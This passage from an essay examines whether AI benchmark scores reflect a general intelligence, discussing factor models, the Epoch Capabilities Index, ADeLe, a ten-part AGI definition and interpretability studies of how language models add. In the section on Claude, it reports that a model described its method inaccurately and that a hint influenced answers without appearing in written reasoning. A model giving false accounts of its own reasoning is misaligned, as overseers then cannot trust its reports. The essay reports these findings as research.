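Another explanation, *mutualism*, doesn't require the tests to overlap. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that children's test scores correlate because abilities that start out unrelated help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and what she reads may improve her reasoning, which helps her work out the meanings of new words.

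In their model, an ability stops growing when it reaches

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$$

where $K_i$ is the limit it would reach on its own, and $M_{ij}$ is how much ability $j$ helps it. Suppose there are only two abilities and each helps the other by the same amount, $m$. Solving the two equations gives

$$x_1 = \frac{K_1 + mK_2}{1 - m^2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{K_2 + mK_1}{1 - m^2}$$

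Even if $K_1$ and $K_2$ are independent, each affects both abilities. If they vary equally from child to child, the correlation between the abilities is $2m/(1+m^2)$. With $m = 0.3$, that is about 0.55, the same as for Thomson's tests A and B. If there are many abilities and each helps every other equally, all the correlations are equal, and one factor fits them perfectly.

Something similar may happen when developers train a language model. For example, training on code might improve a model's ability to follow long instructions, which might then help it with mathematics. This is a conjecture, and van der Maas and colleagues' work on children is not evidence for it.

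Under mutualism, improving one ability would eventually improve others, which makes it harder to interpret an experiment that changes a model. But the pattern of gains should depend on which ability the experimenter trained. Training in code might help mathematics a lot and history hardly at all, while training in history might help history a lot and mathematics hardly at all. If training raised a single factor instead, the relative gains would be the same in both cases.

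### Differences between models and what is inside one

Even if we could exclude both Thomson's explanation and mutualism, a factor that explains differences *between* models need not exist *within* any of them. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden made this argument about people in 2003. Psychologists usually find factors by comparing many people, but that doesn't show that the same factors describe how any one person's mind works.

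With a fixed harness, a single model has one score on each benchmark, so we can't calculate correlations between benchmarks from that model's scores alone. Its level on the factor is its position relative to the other models in the study.

Hotels are a simpler example. Those with better food usually have cleaner rooms and faster lifts, because rich owners spend more on everything. A statistician who compared 500 hotels would find a strong "quality" factor. Differences in the owners' budgets cause this factor, and we wouldn't expect to find a single skill within a hotel that improves both its food and its lifts.

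AI developers also have budgets, and a larger one buys a larger model and more training, which tends to improve results on most benchmarks.

Training data can also make scores on different benchmarks correlate across models. Text from the web mixes law, chemistry, code and much else, so a developer who collects more of it, or removes more of the low-quality text, improves many scores at once. Using the same text isn't enough to produce these correlations, because if every model learned equally well from identical text, the text would create no differences between them.

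Developers also use *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). A student of a strong teacher is likely to be good at many of the same things as its teacher, and better at all of them than a student of a weak teacher. Hundreds of students of a few teachers could therefore dominate the correlations on a leaderboard, just as retrained copies of one model could.

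To learn about the structure of one model's abilities, researchers need to vary something about that model. They could follow it through training and see whether its scores on different benchmarks rise together. But the scores might rise together only because the model keeps learning from mixed text. Training the model on only one narrow subject would be more informative.

### Does the dominant factor measure size?

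Kearns suspected that the general factors in earlier studies mostly reflected the size of the models. To test this, Kearns fitted four versions of a five-factor model to the scores on the 19 sets of questions. The first was an ordinary factor model, and the second added the logarithm of each tested model's parameter count (its number of weights) as an influence on the factors. The other two were the same, except that Kearns first transformed the scores to account for accuracy levelling off near guessing and near 100%.

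In the ordinary version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across the question sets. A model's size predicted its level on this factor moderately well ($R^2$ = 0.474). In Kearns's preferred version, which uses both changes, the dominant factor disappeared. Kearns concludes that the general factor is "illusory" and that the earlier studies had mistaken size for a capability.

A comparison with the version that transformed the scores but left out size makes this conclusion doubtful:

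| Version | Shares of the largest factors | $R^2$ of each with size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Transformed scores, no size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Transformed scores and size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

The dominant factor had already split before Kearns added model size, so the transformation must have caused most of the change. One of the new factors is also more closely related to size than the supposedly illusory factor was.

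The shares depend partly on a choice that the data don't determine. When a model has several factors, an analyst can replace them with combinations of those factors, adjust the loadings to compensate, and get exactly the same fit. The software uses a rule to pick one of these equivalent solutions. Kearns's factors can also correlate with each other, so there could be a more general factor above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

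Kearns also measured the effect of size more directly. For each set of questions, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts scores from parameter count, then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones. The average correlation between these differences was 0.48, compared with 0.64 for the original scores. So parameter count explains part of what the scores have in common, but most of the correlation remains. Some of the rest could come from the amount and quality of training, which parameter count doesn't measure.

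Kearns still has a good case for including size in the analysis. The versions that included it scored better on AIC and BIC, two standard measures that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. The versions without it did slightly better on other measures of fit.

Kearns also tested whether the new factors predict better. Kearns left out each set of questions in turn, used the weakest 80% of models on that set to learn how it related to the others, and then predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's preferred version, 1.47 for a rival method that extracts components without allowing for measurement error, and 3.56 for model size alone. The preferred version beat the rival on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference wasn't statistically significant ($p = 0.64$). About 70% of the average advantage came from a single set, on working out when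 someone was free.

### What a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index means

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most prominent attempt to put models on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks into one measure of "general capability". Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and is similar to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who have taken different exams.

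Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the score that a model $m$ should get on a benchmark $b$:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The software fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to all the published scores together. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models tested on both.

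WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two of the benchmarks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but different slopes. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. A model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The expected score depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave every expected score the same. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless on their own. These two values therefore don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

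Epoch claims that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. In the equation, each point multiplies the odds of success (the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by $e^{\alpha_b}$. A ten-point rise anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. So equal rises have a precise meaning in terms of expected scores, as long as the equation holds for every benchmark.

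Treating equal multiples of the odds as equal amounts of capability is a further assumption. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Epoch notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 15-point gain would make the horizon eight times as long. Progress that looks steady on Epoch's scale would then look exponential on METR's, and neither scale measures how much more reasoning the models do.

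The index also can't show that a single capability exists, because the method assumes one, which Epoch AI describes as its core idea. Under the equation, a more capable model has a higher expected score on *every* benchmark. But a model can lead on some benchmarks and still have a lower index than its rivals. The method treats such a mismatch as noise, whether it comes from luck or from a real strength. Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low index despite being very good in their own field.

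To test the assumption, researchers would have to compare how well one number per model and several numbers per model predict new scores. If several numbers predicted much better, that would be evidence that one isn't enough. Otherwise, one number would be a good summary, although Thomson's example shows that a good summary doesn't have to correspond to a single capacity.

### Rating the demands of each question

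Another way to find out what a suite measures is to start with the questions instead of comparing models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, does this with a method called ADeLe, short for "AI Evaluation with Demand Levels" (Microsoft, *ADeLe*).

The researchers wrote instructions for rating questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover basic abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more skill. GPT-4o used the instructions to rate thousands of questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models.

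For each model and each ability, the team plotted the success rate against the level of demand. They used only questions that demanded no other ability at a higher level, so that a logic question that was hard because of obscure chemistry would not lower a model's logic score. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a logical-reasoning ability of 3.5, for example, should get most level-3 questions right and most level-4 questions wrong.

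This approach avoids part of Borsboom's objection about differences between people. While a factor analysis needs many models, and a model's position can change when researchers add others to the sample, ADeLe can produce a profile from one model's results on individual questions, according to the study's supplement. But the scales represent what the researchers regard as separate abilities. The profile shows that the model fails more often on questions rated higher for logical reasoning, which doesn't establish that the model contains a separate faculty of logical reasoning.

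ADeLe also predicts whether a model will answer a new question correctly. The team reported about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. How impressive this is depends on how often the model succeeds, since always predicting success for a model that gets 80% of questions right would be correct 80% of the time. A harder test is predicting results on kinds of task absent from the data used to build the predictor. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the study's co-authors, reports that ADeLe's predictor did better at this than a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, that was specially trained to make these predictions.

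For each language model, the team trained a separate program to predict success from the questions' ratings, without using the model's ability profile. In the supplement, the team mentions combining the profiles with the ratings only as a possibility. The accurate predictions are therefore evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes questions hard for these models. They are not direct evidence for the ability levels, and still less for the claim that a model contains 18 separate capacities.

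### Prediction and existence

Philosophers who believe that the unobservable entities in scientific theories exist often argue that the theories' accurate predictions would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Someone might make the same kind of argument for a general factor, saying that if a model's results on 11 benchmarks predict its result on a twelfth, there must be something real that all twelve measure.

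This argument is weak when we already know other ways to get the same predictions. Thomson's small abilities and a single factor can produce exactly the same correlations. The best linear prediction of one standardised score from the others depends only on those correlations, so both theories lead to the same prediction, and its accuracy can't be evidence for one theory over the other.

Researchers could still test the theories against each other by training a model on one subject and seeing which other scores rise, though a single trial would not be enough. If only the score for that subject rose, someone who believes in a general factor could say that the training affected only the error term for that subject's test. But if every kind of training had such narrow effects, there would be little left for the factor to explain.

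A factor can be useful even if it doesn't exist as a separate thing. A company choosing between two models for varied office work might reasonably pick the one with the higher index, just as a traveller might rely on a hotel's star rating.

### Ten tenths of general intelligence

Someone who doubts that one quantity causes all the scores can still define general intelligence as a sum. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and count each as 10% of the total. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5 scored 57%:

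| Component (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

Unlike the ECI, the table can show where a model is weak. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

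Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but other choices are just as easy to defend. Suppose we give 20% each to knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, because office work depends on them, and split the other 40% equally among the remaining seven domains. GPT-5's total becomes 74%. If we instead give 20% each to memory storage, vision and speed, the total becomes 43%.

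An equally weighted score also depends on how we divide up the components. Memory appears three times in the list, so it makes up 30% of the total, while mathematics makes up 10%. If we averaged the three kinds of memory into one component and weighted the resulting eight components equally, the same answers would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to about 65%.

Navasardyan and Davtyan measured the same effect on a ranking of 51 models. They merged the two pointing tests into one, merged another pair of near-duplicates, and recalculated the averages. This moved 22 of the models by at least three places. A model designed for robots dropped nine places, and GPT-4o, which was weak at pointing, rose nine. They don't claim the new ranking is the correct one, since merging the tests is also a choice.

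Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that choosing which tasks to include in a test always involves values. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to identify schoolchildren with learning difficulties, and this purpose influenced which abilities counted. "Intelligence" is also a term of praise, so deciding which tasks belong in the test partly means deciding which abilities deserve admiration. Someone still has to choose the tasks before a statistical procedure can find what they have in common.

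When we add the scores, we also assume that strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. A system with full marks on nine components and zero on memory storage would get 90%, as would a system with 90% on each of the ten. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and say the first system would suffer from a kind of amnesia. If general intelligence needs every component, we should perhaps multiply the ten scores or report only the lowest, either of which would give the first system zero. The right rule depends on how the components work together, which we can't learn by testing them separately.

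The components are also hard to test separately. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a model can compensate for poor long-term memory by keeping a huge amount of text in its working memory. Its working memory can then look like long-term memory, but this substitute may fail on a job that lasts for weeks.

So the total is a convention, which is reasonable for a definition as long as people don't treat 57% as a discovery about how much general intelligence GPT-5 has. But some comparisons don't depend on the weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every component, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

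### A museum of everything

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that a bigger suite does not solve the problem of which tasks to include. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. He walks through rooms for particular kinds of things, such as tall things, and finally opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

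Raji and colleagues criticised researchers for treating ImageNet and GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks, as measures of general progress in vision and language. They argued that any such collection is finite and made by particular people for particular purposes, so even if it tests its own tasks well, it can't measure general ability.

A suite of benchmarks can't be a representative sample of the tasks that general intelligence should cover, because nobody has a list of those tasks or knows what proportion should involve chemistry or comforting a friend. A finite sample can be representative when the population is known. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand of them because they know, at least roughly, who the voters are and how to draw a random sample.

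Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply one. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, quote their 2007 definition of the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is a set of environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent achieves its goals in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is the weight of that environment. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, and give more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. This removes the need to choose tasks by hand, but the result still depends on the weights. No procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program in every case, and that length depends on the programming language.

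### One intelligence or many

Oldenburg and colleagues think many disputes over benchmarks come from two conceptions of intelligence. *Intelligence realists* hold that a single, universal process makes systems intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approach it. *Intelligence pluralists* hold that there are many different processes, that we can understand them only in their own contexts, and that ranking different kinds of system is impossible or meaningless.

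Animal navigation illustrates the disagreement. A desert ant finds its way home across bare ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. In a forest, an animal does better by remembering landmarks. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists answer that both animals are solving the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, and only their solutions differ. Pluralists reply that the "same problem" exists only in the description a scientist imposes on the two animals.

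When larger models do better on many tasks, realists see progress toward one general process, while pluralists see a separate improvement on each test. Oldenburg and colleagues relate this disagreement to the old dispute over whether *g* is a real capacity or only a useful statistical construct. The correlations can't show which interpretation is right, for the reasons that Thomson and van der Maas gave.

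A position between the two is also possible. As Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge, their realism combines two separable claims, that intelligence is real and that it is one thing. A person could believe that logical reasoning and verbal comprehension are both real abilities but that no general intelligence underlies them.

Pluralism has its own problem, because if every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, then so does every species that has survived, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. The pluralist ban on comparisons also seems too strict for language models, since people use different models for many of the same jobs. Anyone who cares about the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list has reason to prefer GPT-5 to GPT-4, whether or not those abilities share a common source.

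The dispute matters more when each of two models leads on some tasks, such as when one is better at proofs and the other at understanding speech. A realist thinks there may be a fact about which is more intelligent, even if current tests can't establish it, while a pluralist thinks there is no such fact until someone says what the models are for. A researcher could make progress on the realist's question by showing that some change to a model improves proofs, speech understanding and many other unrelated abilities together. Without such evidence, someone choosing a model for transcription has no reason to consider how well it writes proofs.

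## What evidence from inside the model adds

Comparing many models' scores can't reveal how any one model gets its answers. Some people conclude that no score could show that a model reasons, because whether it reasons depends on how it gets its answers. Researchers can now trace part of what happens inside a model, and their findings help test this argument.

### The argument from mechanism

Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that AI research has treated behaviour as sufficient evidence of intelligence ever since Turing proposed his game. The core of the argument is:

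1. A model reasons only if it gets its answers by a certain kind of process.
2. Different processes can give the same answers.
3. A score depends only on the answers.
4. So a score can't show that a model reasons.

Konigsberg considers the set of mechanisms that could produce a given output. For a right answer to a mathematics problem, these include splitting the problem into parts, recalling a nearly identical problem from training, and exploiting the format of the question. A tester sees the answer but not the mechanism that produced it. Konigsberg thinks a better benchmark could not fix this, because any test that records only inputs and outputs leaves the mechanism unobserved.

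As Block's machine showed, the argument works if "show" means "prove". But evidence seldom proves anything, and the mechanisms in the set aren't equally likely. The set also shrinks as the answers accumulate. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, ten billion times the number of weights in an 8-billion-weight model. If such a model correctly added nearly all of a random sample of these pairs, we could conclude without examining its internals that it wasn't looking up the sums in a stored table.

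One of Konigsberg's best examples from psychology also relies on behaviour, in this case response times. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both depicted the same three-dimensional shape. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees that one shape was rotated from the other, which suggested that they were turning the shape in their minds. Konigsberg also counts changes in a model's answers when a tester rewords a question as evidence about process, and those changes are behaviour too. The argument therefore counts against relying on a single score, but not against inferring a process from well-chosen behaviour.

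There are still good reasons to look inside a model, and Konigsberg wants to do so in addition to testing behaviour. When a person complains of pain, we also know that they have a nervous system and a body like ours. With a model, we usually have only the behaviour. A hospital that uses a model for diagnosis will eventually see a combination of symptoms that no test included, and whether the model diagnoses it correctly may depend on how it produced its answers on the tests. Researchers can also inspect and alter a model's weights, which psychologists have never been able to do with a brain.

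### More than one way to add

The first premise is too strong if it means each capacity requires one particular mechanism. A person can add 36 and 59 on paper, on an abacus or in her head, and a calculator can do it with transistors. Philosophers call a capacity *multiply realisable* when different mechanisms can produce it.

In 1982, David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system: what it computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. "Adds" seems to belong to the first level, since we say that anything that reliably gives the right sums can add. If "reasons" worked the same way, the first premise would be false.

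Many people think that whether a system reasons depends partly on the procedure it uses, which is why Block's machine seems unintelligent to them. But many different procedures might count as reasoning, so it is more defensible to exclude some mechanisms, such as looking up a stored answer, than to require a particular one. A sceptic who accepts this can't dismiss a model just because it works differently from a person, and has to give evidence that it uses one of the excluded mechanisms.

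The mechanism still matters, because two procedures that agree on every test item may disagree on other cases.

### Clocks and helices

Addition is a good test case because everyone agrees on the right answers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three openly available models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

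A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it has an internal state for every token, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they could describe much of the state for a number $a$ with a few simple terms:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The cosine and sine give a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock with $T$ hours. The first term gives a position along a line, which combines with the circle to make a helix.

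To add two numbers, the models seem to turn the clocks. For 36 + 59, the positions would be:

| Hours on the clock | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The 100-hour clock alone may not be enough for this sum, because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it and a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The two-hour clock puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides, so 95 is opposite both 94 and 96. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the AI company Goodfire's summary of a later study, suggests that the small clocks make up for the imprecision of the large ones.

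A pattern like this could exist in a model without affecting its answers, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used *activation patching* to test whether this one does affect them. For example, they might record GPT-J's internal state at the first number in 36 + 59. Then they run the model on 21 + 59, replace the state at the first number with the recorded one, and measure how much the model's score for "95" rises.

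In the layer where inserting the full recorded state had the most effect, it raised the score for the right answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only the part that the helix describes, which takes nine terms, raised the score by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the state did roughly as much damage as removing the whole state. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such influence.

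The evidence is weaker for the central step. Kantamneni and Tegmark found parts of GPT-J that mainly read the helices for the two numbers and produce the helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the calculation in between. They suspect that it uses identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

They also acknowledge that a model may use the clocks together with other methods. The helix for the sum had less influence on Llama's answers than on those of the other two models.

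### What Claude did and what it reported

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by tracing how its internal *features* influenced each other and the answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6.

They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other contained a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gave a last digit of 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

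The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one example, Claude was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year of publication was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers that end in 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

They also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The trace showed the two parallel paths instead. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do them by a separate process.

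A model's description of its method is therefore one more output that needs checking. Konigsberg cites a similar finding, in which a hint about the right option influenced models' answers but didn't appear in their written reasoning. A model that describes its method falsely may still be able to add, just as most people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say how.

The accounts of Claude and GPT-J are similar in that a ten-hour clock gives the last digit and a line gives the rough size, but this doesn't establish that the two models use the same mechanism.

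### Another method or a set of shortcuts?

Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival interpretation from 2024, in which Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". On this view, particular neurons apply rules of thumb, and the model has no single algorithm for addition.

Finding a stored fact such as 6 + 9 = 15 in a model doesn't settle whether it is using shortcuts, because people also memorise the sums of single digits. To find out, we would have to see what the model does with pairs of numbers that were not in its training data. We should also try long numbers, especially in sums such as 2,999,999 + 4, where a carry passes through many digits, and problems that require addition but aren't written as sums.

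The model's mistakes would also be evidence of how it adds. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, which is ten too low, and makes this mistake only when there is something to carry. If a model combines the last digit with a rough estimate of the sum, a bad estimate could make its answer ten too high or too low, even on 32 + 54, which involves no carrying.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions that involve implicit addition, such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. It could instead have moved six places round a circle of months, since earlier work had shown that language models represent the months in a circle.

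The evidence again came from interventions. When Feucht and colleagues moved the model's internal result for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Across all the month questions, this second intervention produced the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

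In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, did much of the computation for numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero instead cut it only to 86%.

These results are hard to explain if the model stores separate lists of answers for sums and for months. Feucht and colleagues tested numbers up to 100, and within that range the model seems to add by an unfamiliar method. Claiming that it can add in general would still require testing it on longer numbers.

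The study also shows how evidence from inside a model can make a failure count less against its abilities. The model often gave the wrong month for questions such as "twenty months after October". But when the researchers moved its internal result into an ordinary sum, the right total (30 for this example) came out in 63% of the interventions on questions it had answered wrongly. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, which the wrong answer alone would not have shown.

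Similar evidence might help answer Harding and Sharadin's question of whether further training brings out an ability or creates it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that further training sharpened patterns that Llama-3.1-8B already had for base-10 numbers. If researchers find a mechanism before the training and the same one working more reliably afterwards, they have some reason to think the ability was already there.

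### "It only predicts the next token"

Sceptics about machine reasoning often start from the fact that a language model only predicts the next token, and conclude that it doesn't reason. They take the claim that a capacity is nothing but a low-level mechanism and add that the capacity therefore isn't really there.

Explaining a model's behaviour in terms of simple operations doesn't show that the model can't reason. Physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules, but that didn't show that nothing is hot. A calculator can add even though it only switches transistors on and off. If a description of low-level operations were enough to rule out reasoning, it would also show that people don't reason, because their neurons only send signals to each other.

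The description "predicts the next token" also leaves the mechanism largely open because, in Marr's terms, it specifies what the model computes but not the procedure it uses. A model that correctly completes "36 + 59 =" with 95 could be recalling the answer, adding the numbers as rotations around a circle, or adding digit by digit and carrying the 1.

So the sceptic needs a further premise, that reasoning requires something a next-token predictor lacks. Some people might say it lacks feeling. In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Someone who thinks reasoning requires feeling should argue for that directly. The fact that a model predicts tokens doesn't support the claim, because a machine that produced whole pages at once might lack feelings too.

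Llama's answer about August is a counterexample to another possible premise, the empirical claim that language models go straight from the words in a question to a likely next word. The model computes the number 14 as an intermediate step, although 14 appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Feucht and colleagues could also change the month the model gave by altering this hidden sum, but they had to make the relevant signals about ten times as strong as normal. Goodfire, whose researchers took part in the study, calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete".

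An intermediate step isn't enough to establish reasoning, since pocket calculators also have intermediate steps. The finding refutes one version of the sceptic's further premise, but people who think the model reasons still have to give their own evidence.

### From addition to reasoning

Borsboom's account of validity requires a real attribute that causes the scores, and researchers might hope to find one inside a model. Freiesleben says they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as the city of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. To be convinced, he would need to see robust links between internal structures and the behaviour we associate with a complex capacity such as reasoning.

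The work on Llama goes only a little way towards this, because its four tasks all involve addition. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) is much broader. It is inspired by a neuroscience theory that the brain has a small "global workspace". Many specialised processes can use the information in this workspace, and people can report it and reason with it.

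To look for something similar in a language model, the researchers calculated how small changes in its internal state affect what it is likely to say, now or later. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the state at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The researchers could use $J_\ell$ to rank the words that any internal state inclines the model to say. The *J-space* is their name for the part of the model's activity that consists of a few such words at a time.

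In one example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It just counted to five, but while it was counting, its J-space contained words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

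This result is hard to reconcile with the view that everything inside a language model concerns the very next token. The J-space does still consist of words the model might say later, partly because the method looks only for such words. In its basic form, the method also misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and the researchers regard it as an imperfect approximation.

The J-space is a better candidate than the addition neurons for something that supports reasoning in general, because the model seems to use it in many kinds of task. But difficult tasks are often the first to suffer when something goes wrong. A very tired person can chat easily and still make mistakes in algebra, which doesn't show that being awake is a mechanism for algebra. We could conclude that the J-space serves reasoning in particular only if suppressing it harmed reasoning more than equally difficult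 tasks of other kinds, and did more harm than suppressing a similar amount of other activity.

Borsboom's standard is even stricter, since *differences* in the attribute have to cause the differences in scores. Suppose two models both have a J-space, but one scores 80% on a reasoning test and the other 60%. The existence of the J-space doesn't explain the gap. Researchers would have to find a property that differs between the two J-spaces and show that changing it changes the score.

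Freiesleben called the findings narrow, and that is therefore less accurate than it was. Researchers have found something that matters for complex reasoning in some models, but they have not yet shown the link he asked for between it and a model's successes and failures across the tasks we call reasoning.

### Samples of inputs and names for mechanisms

Researchers who look inside a model also have to choose which inputs to study, and the mechanism they find may not operate on other inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark used sums whose answers are a single token. Some models, such as Gemma 2, split numbers into separate digits, so they must also have some way of combining them.

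Even in Llama, the 28 neurons are probably not the whole mechanism. When the researchers left only those neurons active in the layer, most of the additional mistakes came from sums of two large numbers. A model that writes out its working or uses a calculator would be following a different process. Feucht and colleagues also warn against assuming that other models use the mechanism they found.

Researchers also need behavioural evidence to interpret what they find inside a model. Feucht and colleagues can call the 28 neurons "addition neurons" because their activity follows the sums and because the model adds badly without them. Without knowing the model's answers, we would see only units whose activity rises and falls at regular intervals. Similarly, researchers have to decide which tasks require reasoning before they can call a mechanism "reasoning", and benchmark designers face the same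 problem.

Naming a mechanism need not be circular if the name leads to predictions that could be false. Feucht and colleagues used ordinary sums to locate the circles, then predicted that altering the same circles would change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, and it did. If it hadn't, they would have had less reason to say that the model uses addition to answer those questions. Someone who claims to have found a mechanism for reasoning could run a similar test by identifying the mechanism with logic puzzles, then checking whether disrupting it also impairs the model's planning and legal arguments but not its spelling.
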